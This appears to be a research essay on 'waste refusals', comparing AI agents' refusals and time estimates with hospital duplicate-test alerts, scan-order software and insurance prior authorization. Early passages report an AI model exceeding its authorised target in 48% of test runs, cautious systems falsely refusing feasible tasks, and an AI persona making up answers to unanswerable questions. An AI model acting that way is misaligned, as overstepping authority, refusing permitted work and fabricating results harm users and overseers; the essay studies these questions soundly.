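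The token figures may be unreliable. Cheng and colleagues also report that models completed many of the supposedly impossible tasks correctly, perhaps because they had memorized the answers in training. But for every model, the number of correct completions equals the number of runs in which it carried on, so there would be no failed runs from which to calculate the tokens used in failed attempts.

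Agents that persist can waste tokens and, worse, go beyond what they were authorised to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that, in a test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

### Estimates of time and effort

Declining a task as wasteful depends on an estimate of how much work it will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked agents how long they would need for tasks such as building a set of software tests or tidying up old code. Their estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten. Estimates given afterwards were even worse. GPT-4o's answer was "30 seconds" for tasks that had run for ten minutes. The estimates were no better when the agent had succeeded.

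This is partly because a language model normally receives text and has no direct access to a clock. It also can't foresee how long a tool will take to respond or how many times a step will fail. Access to a timer or records of similar jobs might therefore help more than a better model would. GPT-4o is old, so these results don't show how accurately the newest agents estimate time.

An error of this size could easily make a waste refusal wrong. Suppose the agent's $600 estimate in the intercom example is off by a factor of five. The transcription could then cost as little as $120 or as much as $3,000. If finding the parcel thief is worth $300 to the manager, the refusal is wrong at $120 and right at $3,000. She could reasonably ask the agent to transcribe one day's recordings first and estimate the total from what that day cost.

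### When the user insists

A system can be right to reverse a refusal if the user adds a reason or a correction. The person who promised to catch the robot gave it a reason to walk, and the student who asked for a sample interview answer corrected ChatGPT's misreading of the request. But a user who only writes "yes, you can" gives the system no new evidence that the task is feasible, and a system that then agrees may be responding only to pressure.

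Giving in can still turn out well, because the refusal may have been false. To tell good judgement from compliance, researchers would have to make the same bare demand after refusals of both feasible and impossible tasks. The cautious system in the earlier example declined 16 feasible tasks and 18 impossible ones. If it reverses 80% of both kinds of refusal, insisting leads to about 13 feasible attempts and 14 futile ones. If it reverses 80% of the false refusals but only 10% of the correct ones, insisting leads to the same 13 feasible attempts but only about 2 futile ones, so the user's demand has prompted a useful check.

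Instructions may change how readily a model declines without improving its judgement, though the evidence is indirect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction made models abstain more, but doubt that it improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty. A user's insistence might just as easily make a model decline less.

A user who insists and succeeds learns to disregard the next refusal. Suppose she has seen ten refusals from a system, one of them wrong, and so estimates that 10% of its refusals are wrong. She insists on the next three and gets a result each time. She has now seen four wrong refusals out of 13, or 31%. If insisting is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 30%, she now has reason to insist on tasks where she previously had reason to accept the refusal.

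That lesson is sound if the three results were real. If the system made them up and she didn't notice, she draws the same lesson even though the refusals were correct. Nahar and colleagues describe earlier research in which an AI-generated persona made up answers to 52% of unanswerable questions, and users accepted those answers more than half the time. People's preference for false answers over refusals makes this mistake more likely, since a user who is satisfied with a result has little reason to check it.

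A user who always accepts refusals never sees what an attempt would have produced, so she can go on accepting false ones without learning that the system could have done the tasks.

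## Hospital systems that block duplicate tests

In many hospitals, doctors order blood tests through software that can warn against or block a test the patient has recently had. This is a waste refusal, since the hospital has judged that a second result would rarely be worth the blood, staff time and money. The software also records whether the doctor ordered the test anyway, so these studies measure what doctors did rather than their opinions.

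Doctors often repeat a test by accident. In *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014), Gary Procop, who helped lead Cleveland Clinic's work on duplicate tests, said that no doctor wants to order an unnecessary test, but that finding the earlier result took several clicks, too many for a busy doctor. A doctor who overlooked the earlier result may be glad to see it, but one who has seen it and still wants another test has less reason to stop, because the doctor neither gives the blood nor pays for the test.

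### How the software finds a repeat

The Canadian province of Alberta has one electronic system for patient records and laboratory results. Weyant, Zelyas and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support*, describe how it handles 23 blood tests for infection and immunity:

1. A doctor selects a test, and the software looks up the patient's earlier results, which go back to February 2014.
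2. The software compares the order with the rule for that test. Some rules look for an earlier positive result for an antibody that can last for decades. Others look for the same test within the past seven days (three for some tests), or for a missing test that should have come first.
3. If a rule applies, the software shows an alert with the reason and, for a repeat, the date of the earlier test. It sometimes suggests a more useful test.
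4. The doctor drops the order, changes it or overrides the alert.

Earlier positive results caused 82.5% of the alerts and recent repeats caused 14.9%. The rules make exceptions for some patients, such as organ donors.

Alberta's alert is a soft stop, meaning the doctor can click a button to proceed with the order. A hard stop works the same way except that it has no such button. At Cleveland Clinic's main campus, the screen shows the earlier result, and a doctor who still wants the test has to call the laboratory, explain why, and get an override code.

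Small choices in the rules affect what the software catches. When the University of Iowa's hospital installed a new record system in 2009, its automatic check could cancel a second order for sodium but missed a sodium order placed alongside a panel of tests that already included sodium (Krasowski, Chudzik and colleagues, 2015, *Promoting improved utilization of laboratory testing*).

Hospitals also choose when an alert appears. CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, lists four options: when the doctor opens the patient's chart, opens the ordering screen, selects the test or signs the order. An alert about daily blood counts is best shown at signing, because the software has no record of how often the doctor wants the test until then.

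### What doctors did after an alert

In the Iowa system's first five months, doctors overrode its general warning about duplicates more than 95% of the time. The hospital replaced the warning with automatic cancellation in October 2009.

Cleveland Clinic also began with a soft stop, which doctors ignored, and introduced its hard stop in 2011. Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing duplicate testing*, found that the hard stop was 92.3% effective, compared with 42.6% for a soft stop. The hard stop saved $16.08 per alert, and the soft stop saved $3.52.

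Some of this difference probably arises because Cleveland Clinic used hard stops at its main campus and soft ones at its regional hospitals. About half the practitioners at the regional hospitals were in private practice, and many still wrote their orders by hand and gave them to a clerk, who would be in a poor position to drop a doctor's order after seeing an alert.

The gap has since widened. In 2024, the hard stop appeared 14,952 times and doctors obtained an override for 107 tests, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* page. The soft stops were only about 15% effective, but they prevented more tests (20,086 compared with 14,845) because they appeared far more often. The 15% rate implies that they appeared about 134,000 times and that doctors dismissed them about 114,000 times.

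The best evidence that a soft stop can work comes from a randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In *Point of care randomization (POCR) engine*, Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested an alert for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months and is rarely useful to repeat within 30 days. Between May and August 2025, whenever a doctor at one of three hospitals began to order a repeat, the software randomly assigned the patient to the alert group (172 patients) or the no-alert group (161 patients). In the alert group, the doctor saw the date and result of the earlier test, or a note that the result was pending, along with advice against repeating it. The software then removed the order unless the doctor chose to keep it.

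Doctors signed 18 repeat orders in the group with the alert and 104 in the group without it. They dismissed the alert for 34 patients by pressing "lab still needed", but never signed the order for 16 of them. Counting button presses would therefore give an override rate of 20%, although only 10% of the alerts led to a test order. In those 16 cases, the doctors may have looked at the earlier result again, or an interruption may have given them time to reconsider.

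The log in the Seoul study of drug alerts had the opposite fault. It recorded some alerts as heeded even though doctors soon re-entered the same prescription. The UCLA trial avoided this by counting every repeat order that doctors signed during the hospital stay.

The group without the alert also helps check other hospitals' claims. Doctors in that group left about 35% of the orders unsigned without being alerted. At that rate, doctors in the alert group would have left about 61 of their 172 orders unsigned anyway, so the alert stopped about 93 of the 154 orders they didn't sign. Cleveland Clinic has no such comparison group and counts every hard stop without an override as an unnecessary test prevented. Some of those doctors would have dropped the order anyway, and others may have ordered the test after the 24-hour block ended, in which case the block only delayed it.

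Alberta's doctors overrode even fewer alerts than UCLA's, 146 of 23,053 in the year from October 2023. But the alerts appeared only for electronic orders, and many doctors outside hospitals still order on paper. The laboratory therefore applied similar rules when the samples arrived and cancelled another 90,749 tests, which saved it work, although the patients had already had their blood drawn.

Paper orders explain only part of the large number of laboratory cancellations, although Weyant and colleagues consider them the main cause. About 53,000 of the cancelled tests belonged to prenatal panels, which had no alerts even when doctors ordered them electronically. Weyant and colleagues also had no figures from before the alerts, so they could not measure how much ordering had changed.

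Soft stops have had equally mixed results elsewhere. In *Effects of automated alerts on unnecessarily repeated serology tests*, Niès, Colombet and colleagues (2010) found that doctors in the cardiovascular surgery department of a Paris hospital went ahead after 380 of 500 alerts about repeat hepatitis B tests. *A Campus Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS* reports that doctors at NYU Langone's hospitals in New York dropped nearly 37,000 orders for complete blood counts after 193,000 alerts. *Once-per-visit alerts* (2019) covers 18 tests that patients seldom need twice in one hospital stay.

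| Hospital | What the soft stop was for | Orders dropped after an alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa, 2009 | Duplicate tests in general | Under 5% |
| Cleveland Clinic's community hospitals, 2024 | Duplicate tests in general | About 15% |
| NYU Langone, over 2.5 years | Complete blood counts | 19% |
| Paris, 2006–2007 | Hepatitis B tests repeated within 90 days | 24% |
| A 1,200-bed academic centre, 2012–2016 | 18 tests repeated in the same stay | 54.5% |
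| UCLA, 2025 | HbA1c repeated within 30 days | 90% |
| Iowa, 2011–2014 | Genetic tests the patient had already had | 93% |
| Alberta, 2023–2024 | Tests for infection and immunity | 99.4% |

The high figures at the bottom are not typical of alerts against wasteful care. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* reports favourable results in 12 of 28 studies in primary care.

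### Why some soft stops worked and others failed

Much of the variation seems to depend on whether the rule was right, as with the two Iowa alerts. A general warning about duplicates covers many tests that doctors have reason to repeat, because the patient's condition may have changed. An inherited gene doesn't change, so repeating a genetic test makes sense only if the first result was wrong or the method has improved. Doctors dropped 99 repeat orders for genetic tests and overrode seven alerts. In five of the seven cases, the test had changed since the patient last had it, so those overrides corrected mistakes in the rule.

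The Paris and Alberta systems covered the same test, for a hepatitis B protein that indicates current infection. Alberta's alert appeared only if the patient had been tested in the past seven days, and doctors overrode none of the 664 alerts. The Paris alert appeared if the patient had been tested in the past 90 days, a period a hospital committee chose because it is the average incubation time of the disease. But an infection too recent to show up in one test could show up in another a few weeks later, so a doctor could reasonably want to repeat a negative test within that period.

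Niès and colleagues report that doctors accepted 86% of the alerts when the earlier result was positive and 48% when it was negative. This fits the same explanation, but the figures are unreliable. The rejected alerts add up to 868, the total number of repeat tests in the study, including 538 done before the alerts existed.

The Paris alerts may have had a larger effect than the 24% figure shows. Repeats made up 15.5% of tests before the alerts and 15.8% afterwards, but the share had been rising every month until the alerts began and then levelled off.

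Doctors overrode almost half of the once-per-visit alerts, even though the study describes these alerts as highly specific for unnecessary orders. Compliance varied with the test, the type of clinician and how many alerts the clinician had received, among other factors.

Showing the earlier result helps only if it answers the doctor's question. Last week's HbA1c usually answers it because HbA1c changes slowly, but a blood count can change overnight. At NYU, doctors who overrode the alert often typed "trend" or "monitor" as the reason, and an old count can't show whether the patient has improved since. This may explain why the Cleveland Clinic and Paris alerts did badly even though they showed earlier results.

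UCLA's alert also dropped the order unless the doctor acted, whereas the Paris alert opened beside the ordering window and left the order in place. The UCLA trial compared the complete alert with no alert, so it can't separate the effect of this default from the effects of the earlier result or the advice.

Some evidence from Iowa suggests that defaults affect ordering even without an alert. In July 2012, the hospital limited how often doctors could repeat a test through a single order. Doctors could still place unlimited separate orders, yet tests for albumin, a blood protein that changes over days, fell by 36%. Orders for frequently used tests as a whole fell by 8%. The hospital began showing doctors the price of most tests in the same month, so the new limits may not explain the entire drop. Still, many doctors had evidently been choosing frequent tests because the menu made it easy, and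 didn't want them enough to place separate orders.

### Alert fatigue

Hospitals often blame ignored warnings on alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts unread after seeing many irrelevant ones. That cause is hard to establish from an override rate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one defined how to measure alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

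Ray and colleagues argue that doctors who override some types of alert much more than others are probably still distinguishing between them. Similar override rates for all types, including the most important, would be a stronger sign of alert fatigue. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting drop in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other causes.

Cleveland Clinic's soft stops come closest to showing such a fall. Today's Hospitalist reported in 2014 that they cut duplicates by slightly more than half, but in 2024 they were only about 15% effective. Cleveland Clinic also reports that doctors have dismissed a growing share of the alerts, but these figures do not show which dismissals were appropriate. The hospital added blood counts to its hard-stop list in 2021. If it expanded the soft stops in the same way, doctors may have been dismissing more alerts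 because more of the alerts were wrong.

The Iowa warning fits the fatigue explanation less well. Doctors were overriding it at a very high rate within five months of its launch, although they may have brought the habit from an earlier system. They responded much better to the later genetic alert, which appeared only two or three times a month across the hospital. But the general warning was no longer in use by then, so the comparison does not show that doctors would have noticed the genetic alert among hundreds of others.

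UCLA's trial was very unlikely to have caused alert fatigue, because it lasted three months and 81% of the 249 clinicians had only one patient in it. UCLA has since turned the alert on for every adult inpatient and added alerts for cholesterol and thyroid tests, so its doctors now see more of them. Alberta's alerts remained effective for a year. Weyant and colleagues caution that some doctors may have accepted these alerts without considering the reason, which would be a problem when the rule was wrong.

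The best protection against passive acceptance is a way to find and correct bad rules. In Alberta, doctors overrode 8 of 124 alerts for a test that detects recent hepatitis B infection, the highest override rate of any test. The original rule triggered an alert if the patient had ever tested positive on a broader hepatitis B test, even very recently, when a doctor might most want to know whether the infection was new. In August 2024, the laboratory limited the rule to positive results more than six months old.

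### Sending fewer alerts

A hospital can also predict which alerts doctors will accept and stop sending the rest. Researchers trained a predictive model on 60,399 alerts about duplicate tests at eight hospitals in the US Partners HealthCare system. Doctors were less likely to comply when the patient's previous result had been abnormal, or when they placed the order outside a visit, such as during a phone call. Given one alert that a doctor accepted and one that a doctor overrode, the model would rank the accepted one higher 82% of the time. In past data, it could have avoided more than 1,900 alerts while letting through fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests.

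Such a model predicts what doctors will do, not whether they are right. If doctors routinely override a valid alert, the model will learn to suppress it. This does little harm at first, because the doctors were already ignoring the alert, but the hospital loses the record of overrides that might have prompted it to improve the alert's wording.

Stanford's hospitals tried predicting the test result instead. *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* explains that this might be necessary because simple rules can identify only some wasteful repeats, such as HbA1c tests less than 24 hours apart, while most tests that add little information are harder to spot. A model can use the patient's vital signs and other results to estimate whether a new result would be normal or much the same as the last.

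*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025) tested a soft stop that appeared when a model predicted a stable blood count, in a randomized trial of 9,270 admissions. In the 52 hours after the alert, patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts, compared with 1.82 without it, a reduction of 15%. The researchers found no adverse effect on the safety outcomes they measured. The reduction is much smaller than at UCLA, but a blood count is much more likely to be worth repeating than an HbA1c test. When researchers showed 15 physicians a similar tool, the physicians said on average that the model should be 90% certain before it interrupted them.

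An ordering screen can also mark the tests a patient has already had, without interrupting the doctor. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an emergency department that turned its order lists into visual checklists of this kind. This suits accidental repeats, since a doctor who means to repeat a test can carry on.

Interruptions are also easier to justify for expensive tests. Cleveland Clinic notifies doctors when a test costs $500 or more. It estimates that these notices averted 835 tests in 2024 and saved $639,782, more than six times as much as its hard stops. This is useful evidence that people sometimes respond to a price, because none of the chatbot experiments tested a refusal that cited cost. But Cleveland Clinic doesn't report how many notices doctors ignored, or how many of the averted tests they would have dropped anyway.

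### The case against hard stops

A doctor can override a mistaken soft stop with a click, but correcting a mistaken hard stop takes longer, and the patient may have to wait for treatment. A 2018 systematic review found reports of delayed care and of clinicians avoiding the part of the software that contained a hard stop. A doctor might do this by ordering on paper or choosing a panel that includes the blocked test. If the software lets doctors proceed by giving a reason, they can also enter an inaccurate one.

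TechTarget, a technology publisher, reports that clinicians accepted hard stops well in two of the reviewed studies, one of which attributed this to the low number of alerts. The reviewers still recommended involving users throughout the design and watching carefully for harm.

The best-known example of delay comes from a randomized trial at the University of Pennsylvania with 1,981 clinicians. The software displayed a nearly hard stop when clinicians tried to prescribe warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The combination can be dangerous, so this was a harm refusal. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it.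 *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* (International Business Times) reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients came to harm, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

The trial produced 194 near-hard stops, or about one known delay for every 49 stops. The measure of success could not detect these delays, because a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed would count as having made the desired response, just like one who avoided a dangerous combination.

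A blocked duplicate test should delay treatment much less often than a blocked drug, since the doctor usually has a recent result to work from. But even rare delays could outweigh the savings, because routine tests are cheap. Cleveland Clinic's hard stops saved about $6.65 per blocked test in 2024. At a hypothetical rate of one harmful delay per 1,000 blocks, the policy would save money only if each delay cost less than $6,650. This calculation leaves out the benefit to patients of having less blood drawn.

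### Appeals and doctors' part in choosing the tests

Defenders of hard stops can cite Cleveland Clinic, where the whole medical staff reviewed the first list of about a dozen tests and the doctors insisted on a way to appeal. The list later grew to nearly 1,300 tests that doctors could not order more than once a day. Doctors asked the hospital to remove only a handful, and it agreed. Cleveland Clinic says that its restrictions have never interrupted patient care because a doctor can always get an override, but its published figures cover only overrides and savings and don't measure delays.

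Doctors used the appeal for 3% of their orders in the early years and for 0.7% of hard stops in 2024. This could mean that the rules are nearly always right, or that a phone call is too much trouble. Procop's explanation is consistent with both. If getting a test takes extra steps, he said, "many will live without the duplicate." A call takes several minutes instead of a click, which should discourage doctors who have little use for the test but could also discourage a busy doctor with a good reason. Doctors wanted few tests removed from the list, and that is better evidence for the rules than the low number of calls.

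From July 2012, Iowa's approval system required doctors to get approval from a specialist, usually a pathologist, for 170 tests that outside laboratories performed. Orders for these tests fell by 23%, and the reviewers turned down 60% of the requests. Krasowski and colleagues could not count the doctors who saw the restriction and gave up without asking, some of whom might have had good reason to order a test.

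*Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop” alerts* (Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of alert in the same hospital, which avoids the difference between sites in the Cleveland Clinic comparison. The 652-bed hospital in New York State was testing patients on laxatives for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhoea. Of 89 patients who tested positive, 35 had received a laxative in the previous 48 hours. The laxative could have caused their diarrhoea, and patients can also test positive if they carry the bacterium without being ill from it.

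The hospital first introduced a soft stop. For six months, a physician also contacted everyone who ignored it and asked them to cancel the test. The hospital's standardized rate of *C. difficile* infections did not change. In the second phase, a hard stop prevented doctors from ordering the test for any patient on laxatives, and the rate fell significantly.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes over the three years may have contributed to the fall. The hard stop also followed months of education and personal contact, and might have worked less well without them. A more basic problem is that blocking tests can lower the reported infection rate without preventing any infections, and hospitals face financial penalties for high rates. A patient on laxatives can still have a real infection, and the comparison did not count missed or delayed diagnoses.

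Researchers could use UCLA's randomization software to compare soft and hard stops more fairly. The software could assign each repeat order to a soft or a hard stop when the doctor placed it, and researchers could then measure the number of tests and the number of patients treated late under each.

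## Scan orders and insurance approvals that depend on what the doctor reports

The software that blocked duplicate tests found the earlier result in the hospital's own records, so a doctor could dispute the rule but not easily change the evidence. Software that assesses scan orders relies on the doctor to enter why the patient needs the scan, and insurers rely largely on what the doctor reports when they decide whether to pay for an operation. In both cases, the doctor can change the decision by reporting a different reason. The manager in the intercom example could likewise say that the parcel held jewellery, and users of shared computers can request more computing time than they need.

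A doctor who expects a refusal can give false information in the first request, and the log will then show an ordinary approval. Hospital records show which scans doctors ordered, and insurers' figures show how many denials led to an appeal. Most of the evidence on lying to insurers comes from surveys of what doctors say they have done or would do.

### How a reason becomes a score

Aurora Health Care, a hospital group in Wisconsin, uses a program called ACR Select to judge orders for expensive scans. Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, describe how it works:

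1. The doctor selects a scan, such as a CT of the head, and a reason from a fixed list, such as "headache".
2. The program looks up a score from 1 to 9 for that scan and reason, taking account of the patient's age and sex. The scores come from a committee of the American College of Radiology.
3. If the score is below 7 and another option would score higher for the same reason, a window shows the score and up to seven alternatives.
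4. The doctor cancels the order, replaces it or continues. The original order stands unless the doctor changes it.

The alert is a soft stop, meant mostly to prevent waste, although a needless CT also exposes the patient to radiation. A head CT scores 3 if the doctor selects "headache" and 9 if the doctor selects "thunderclap headache", a sudden, severe kind that can signal bleeding in the brain. The program has no other information about the headache, so whether the alert appears depends on which menu entry the doctor picks.

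### Trials in Wisconsin and Germany

Doyle and colleagues randomly assigned 3,511 doctors and other clinicians at Aurora to see the alerts or to order as before. Over a year, clinicians without the alerts ordered an average of 17.0 scans of the kind that would have triggered one. The alerts reduced this by 1.1 scans, or about 6%, with no sign that the effect wore off. The total number of expensive scans did not change significantly, which is not very surprising, because 69% of the alerts suggested at least one other expensive scan.

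Some of the 6% could be relabelling, with doctors ordering the same scan but giving a better-scoring reason. Doyle and colleagues compared the reasons given in the two groups and found no significant difference (p = 0.56), but they describe this test as limited. Each clinician ordered about 108 expensive scans a year, so even if the whole reduction of 1.1 scans came from relabelling, only about 1% of the reasons would have changed. A comparison of all the reasons could easily miss that. The result makes widespread relabelling unlikely, but it doesn't establish that doctors ordered fewer scans. The researchers also found no evidence that clinicians had passed orders to colleagues who didn't get the alerts.

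The MIDAS trial tested a European version of the same criteria, the ESR iGuide, in 26 departments of three German university hospitals. Morton, in *CDSS fails to reduce inappropriate imaging orders*, gives the share of requests that the software rated inappropriate:

| Departments | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With advice | 7.6% (1,007 of 13,338) | 6.4% (461 of 7,206) |
| Without advice | 6.3% (1,367 of 21,625) | 5.2% (518 of 10,055) |

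*Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imaging Requests* (Barkhausen, Dijk and colleagues, 2025) found that the software's advice had no significant effect on the share of inappropriate requests (p = 0.69), which fell by just over one percentage point in both groups. Doctors rarely changed a request after the software rated it inappropriate, and a few switched to something even less appropriate. According to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests*, the researchers had expected about 20% of requests to be inappropriate at the start, but the actual share was much lower, which left less room for improvement. All the departments stopped using the software after the trial.

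These percentages also leave out requests that received no score. *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging* (Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues, 2025) reports that these made up 48% of nearly 129,000 valid requests. Sometimes none of the catalogue's more than 15,000 options fitted the patient. Many other unscored requests were for routine images before or after an operation, for which the hospitals had added their own reasons to the list. Some entries made no sense, such as an X-ray of the foot for a headache. The trial can't show how many of the unscored requests were inappropriate.

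A fourth hospital had to leave the trial because it let doctors type their own reasons for a scan. The software could score only 6,767 of 42,855 requests there, and training the doctors did not help enough. A doctor who types her own reason may describe the patient more accurately than the menu allows, but she also avoids the software's advice, even if she doesn't mean to. At Aurora, which had banned typed reasons, fewer than a quarter of expensive scans went unscored.

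AI can extract a reason from typed text and bring more requests within the rules. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes a study of 266,029 outpatient orders in which AI analysis raised the share of scored orders from 30% to 52%. Extracting the reason would make some misstatements harder because the doctor's notes would have to support it, although the doctor also writes the notes.

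### When the reason does not match the record

The best-known check on doctors' entries comes from the emergency department of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Doctors there who wanted a CT scan for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, had to enter the patient's risk factors and the result of a blood test called D-dimer into decision-support software. In a low-risk patient, a normal D-dimer makes a clot unlikely, so the software advised against the scan. *Examining clinical decision support integrity* (Gupta and Raja, 2014) compared the D-dimer results doctors entered with the laboratory's own records.

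Doctors entered the D-dimer correctly for 1,175 of 1,296 patients, an error rate of 9.3%. In 55 cases (4.2%), a wrong entry prevented an alert. The other errors made no difference to the order. According to Ridley, in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software*, doctors in 15 of the 55 cases reported a raised D-dimer when the laboratory had already returned a normal one. In the other 40, they entered that nobody had ordered the test, although the laboratory had a normal result. Doctors later cancelled 21 of the 55 scans, and the other 34 found no embolism.

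Gupta and Raja write that some of these entries "may be intentionally erroneous", but they had no way to assess motive. A busy doctor could misread a result or not know that a colleague had ordered the test. The 21 cancellations are more consistent with mistakes than with lying, since a doctor who had lied to get a scan would presumably want to keep it. Kalra, Bernardo and colleagues (2024), in *Justification*, add that the record may be wrong or the patient's condition hard to classify. In the German hospital with typed reasons, the researchers trained doctors to pick the listed reason nearest to the one they meant, so some mismatches there would have come from following instructions.

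On the other hand, 4.2% may understate how often doctors avoided an alert that accurate entries would have triggered. Many of the 1,296 patients had a high risk or a raised D-dimer, so accurate entries would not have triggered an alert for them. The rate should be calculated only from orders that should have triggered an alert, but the published summaries don't give that number.

A similar check on X-rays of injured ankles found even fewer contradictions, but it had much less to compare. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* (Tajmir, Raja and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 158 patients' charts. The doctor's entry contradicted the notes in two of them (1.3%) and agreed in about 17. In the rest, the notes were too incomplete to tell. Two contradictions in roughly 19 comparable charts is much less reassuring than 1.3%, though the sample is far too small to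 generalise from.

The same trial shows why a hospital shouldn't judge such software by compliance alone. Doctors who saw the advice followed the guideline for ankle X-rays in 93% of visits, compared with 62% for the others, yet they X-rayed more ankles (64% of visits compared with 49%). Their patients also had about twice as many fractures, which could explain the extra X-rays. Doctors who tailored their entries to the rule could also produce this pattern, but the difference in fractures is a simpler explanation.

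These hospitals gave doctors little reason to lie, because a doctor could dismiss the advice and order the scan anyway, and many did. In an earlier Medicare project with similar software, doctors changed or cancelled only about 6% of the orders it rated inappropriate, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *appropriateness of imaging orders not improved by clinical decision support systems*. Some doctors who ignore such advice are probably wrong to do so. Diagnostic Imaging's *Clinical Decision Support Increases PE Diagnoses* (2016) reports that scans ordered against the Boston software's advice found fewer embolisms than scans that followed it. Low rates of false entry at a soft stop are therefore weak evidence of what doctors do when they can't proceed.

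### Prior authorization and the temptation to lie

Prior authorization requires a doctor to get an insurer's approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. In the United States, the doctor's office sends the insurer the patient's diagnosis and supporting records, and the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary under the plan. A denial is usually a waste refusal, though some denials only mean that a document was missing. A denial acts as a hard stop on payment, but the patient can appeal, or pay for the treatment herself if she can afford it.

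Freeman, Rathore and colleagues (1999), in *Lying for patients*, asked 169 American internists whether they would deceive an insurer in six imagined cases. For heart bypass surgery, 57.7% were willing, compared with 34.8% for a screening mammogram and 2.5% for cosmetic nose surgery. Willingness was highest in areas where managed care, which controls spending more tightly, was dominant. The doctors evidently still cared about the truth, since they were most willing to lie when a refusal would have done the patient most harm, and few would lie to get a treatment they probably agreed was not worth covering.

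In *Physician manipulation of reimbursement rules for patients* (Wynia and colleagues, 2000), 28% of the 720 doctors who replied to a survey said they had exaggerated the severity of a patient's condition to get coverage, 24% said they had changed the diagnosis on a bill, and 10% said they had reported symptoms the patient didn't have. According to California Healthline's *PHYSICIANS*, 37% of the doctors said that patients had asked them to deceive an insurer. Medical Economics' *managed care can lying be good medicine* includes an anecdote in which the idea came from an insurer's clerk, who said that "headache" would get a CT scan approved.

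Both surveys are more than 25 years old, and about a third of the doctors Wynia and colleagues approached did not reply. Some who replied may have concealed behaviour that could count as fraud, while others may have reported judgement calls about borderline cases as exaggeration. The surveys are still good evidence that many doctors regarded giving a false reason as a legitimate way to help a patient. But the 28% figure is a share of doctors, not requests, so a doctor who exaggerated twice in a year would count the same as one who did it every day.

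Relias Media's *Study* describes a 2004 survey by Rachel Werner and colleagues in which 11% of physicians and 26% of the public supported misrepresenting a patient's symptoms to an insurer. Support was higher when an appeal would take a long time or was likely to fail. These were again opinions about imagined cases, but they suggest that if an insurer makes appeals harder, some people who would have appealed may misrepresent symptoms instead of accepting the denial.

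### What appeals reveal about denials

The fullest figures on what happens after a denial concern Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the US government's insurance for older and disabled people. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) gives the numbers for that year:

| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Requests | 52.8 million |
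| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million (7.7% of requests) |
| Appealed | about 470,000 (11.5% of denials) |
| Overturned in full or in part | about 380,000 (80.7% of appeals) |

The 80.7% figure covers only the denials that patients and doctors chose to appeal, and they have most reason to appeal when the case is strong and the treatment matters. The other 3.6 million denials probably include a larger share of correct ones, so the figure doesn't mean that four in five of all denials were wrong.

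Overturned denials make up about 9% of all denials, so based on the figures alone, the error rate could be anywhere from about 9%, if every denial that nobody appealed was right, to about 98%, if every one of them was wrong. These limits assume that an appeal always reaches the right answer. Insurers also overturn denials when the doctor sends a document missing from the first request. In such a case the patient should have had the treatment all along, although the insurer may have judged correctly on what it had received.

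The success rate also depends on how the appeal works. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the insurer to review the appeal more carefully. In traditional Medicare, which requires approval for far fewer services, only 28.7% of first appeals succeeded in 2022. Estimating the error rate of all denials would require independent doctors to review a random sample that included denials nobody appealed.

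KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and that 67% of appealed denials were overturned. The denial rate is much higher than in the earlier figures and the overturn rate is lower, but the two sets aren't comparable because the newer one covers only the largest insurers and weights each by its number of members, not its number of requests. That gives more weight to UnitedHealth Group, which has the most members, receives relatively few requests per member, and denied 17% of standard requests.

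An insurer with a higher denial rate doesn't necessarily issue more denials per member. In 2024, UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of requests and Elevance Health denied 4.2%. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth received one, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Elevance may have required approval for many services that it nearly always approved.

### AI in denials and appeals

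In January 2026, Medicare began a trial called WISeR that uses AI and other technology to review approval requests in six states for services it considers vulnerable to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds and electrical nerve stimulators. Private insurers already use AI in their reviews, and KFF thinks such technology partly explains why the typical answer now takes about a day.

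It is much harder to tell whether AI denies more requests or makes more mistakes than human reviewers. The federal rules that produced the 2025 figures require insurers to publish the percentage of requests they denied, but not which decisions involved AI. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report when they used AI. Even then, a difference in denial rates wouldn't show which decisions were right, particularly if insurers gave AI the simpler cases.

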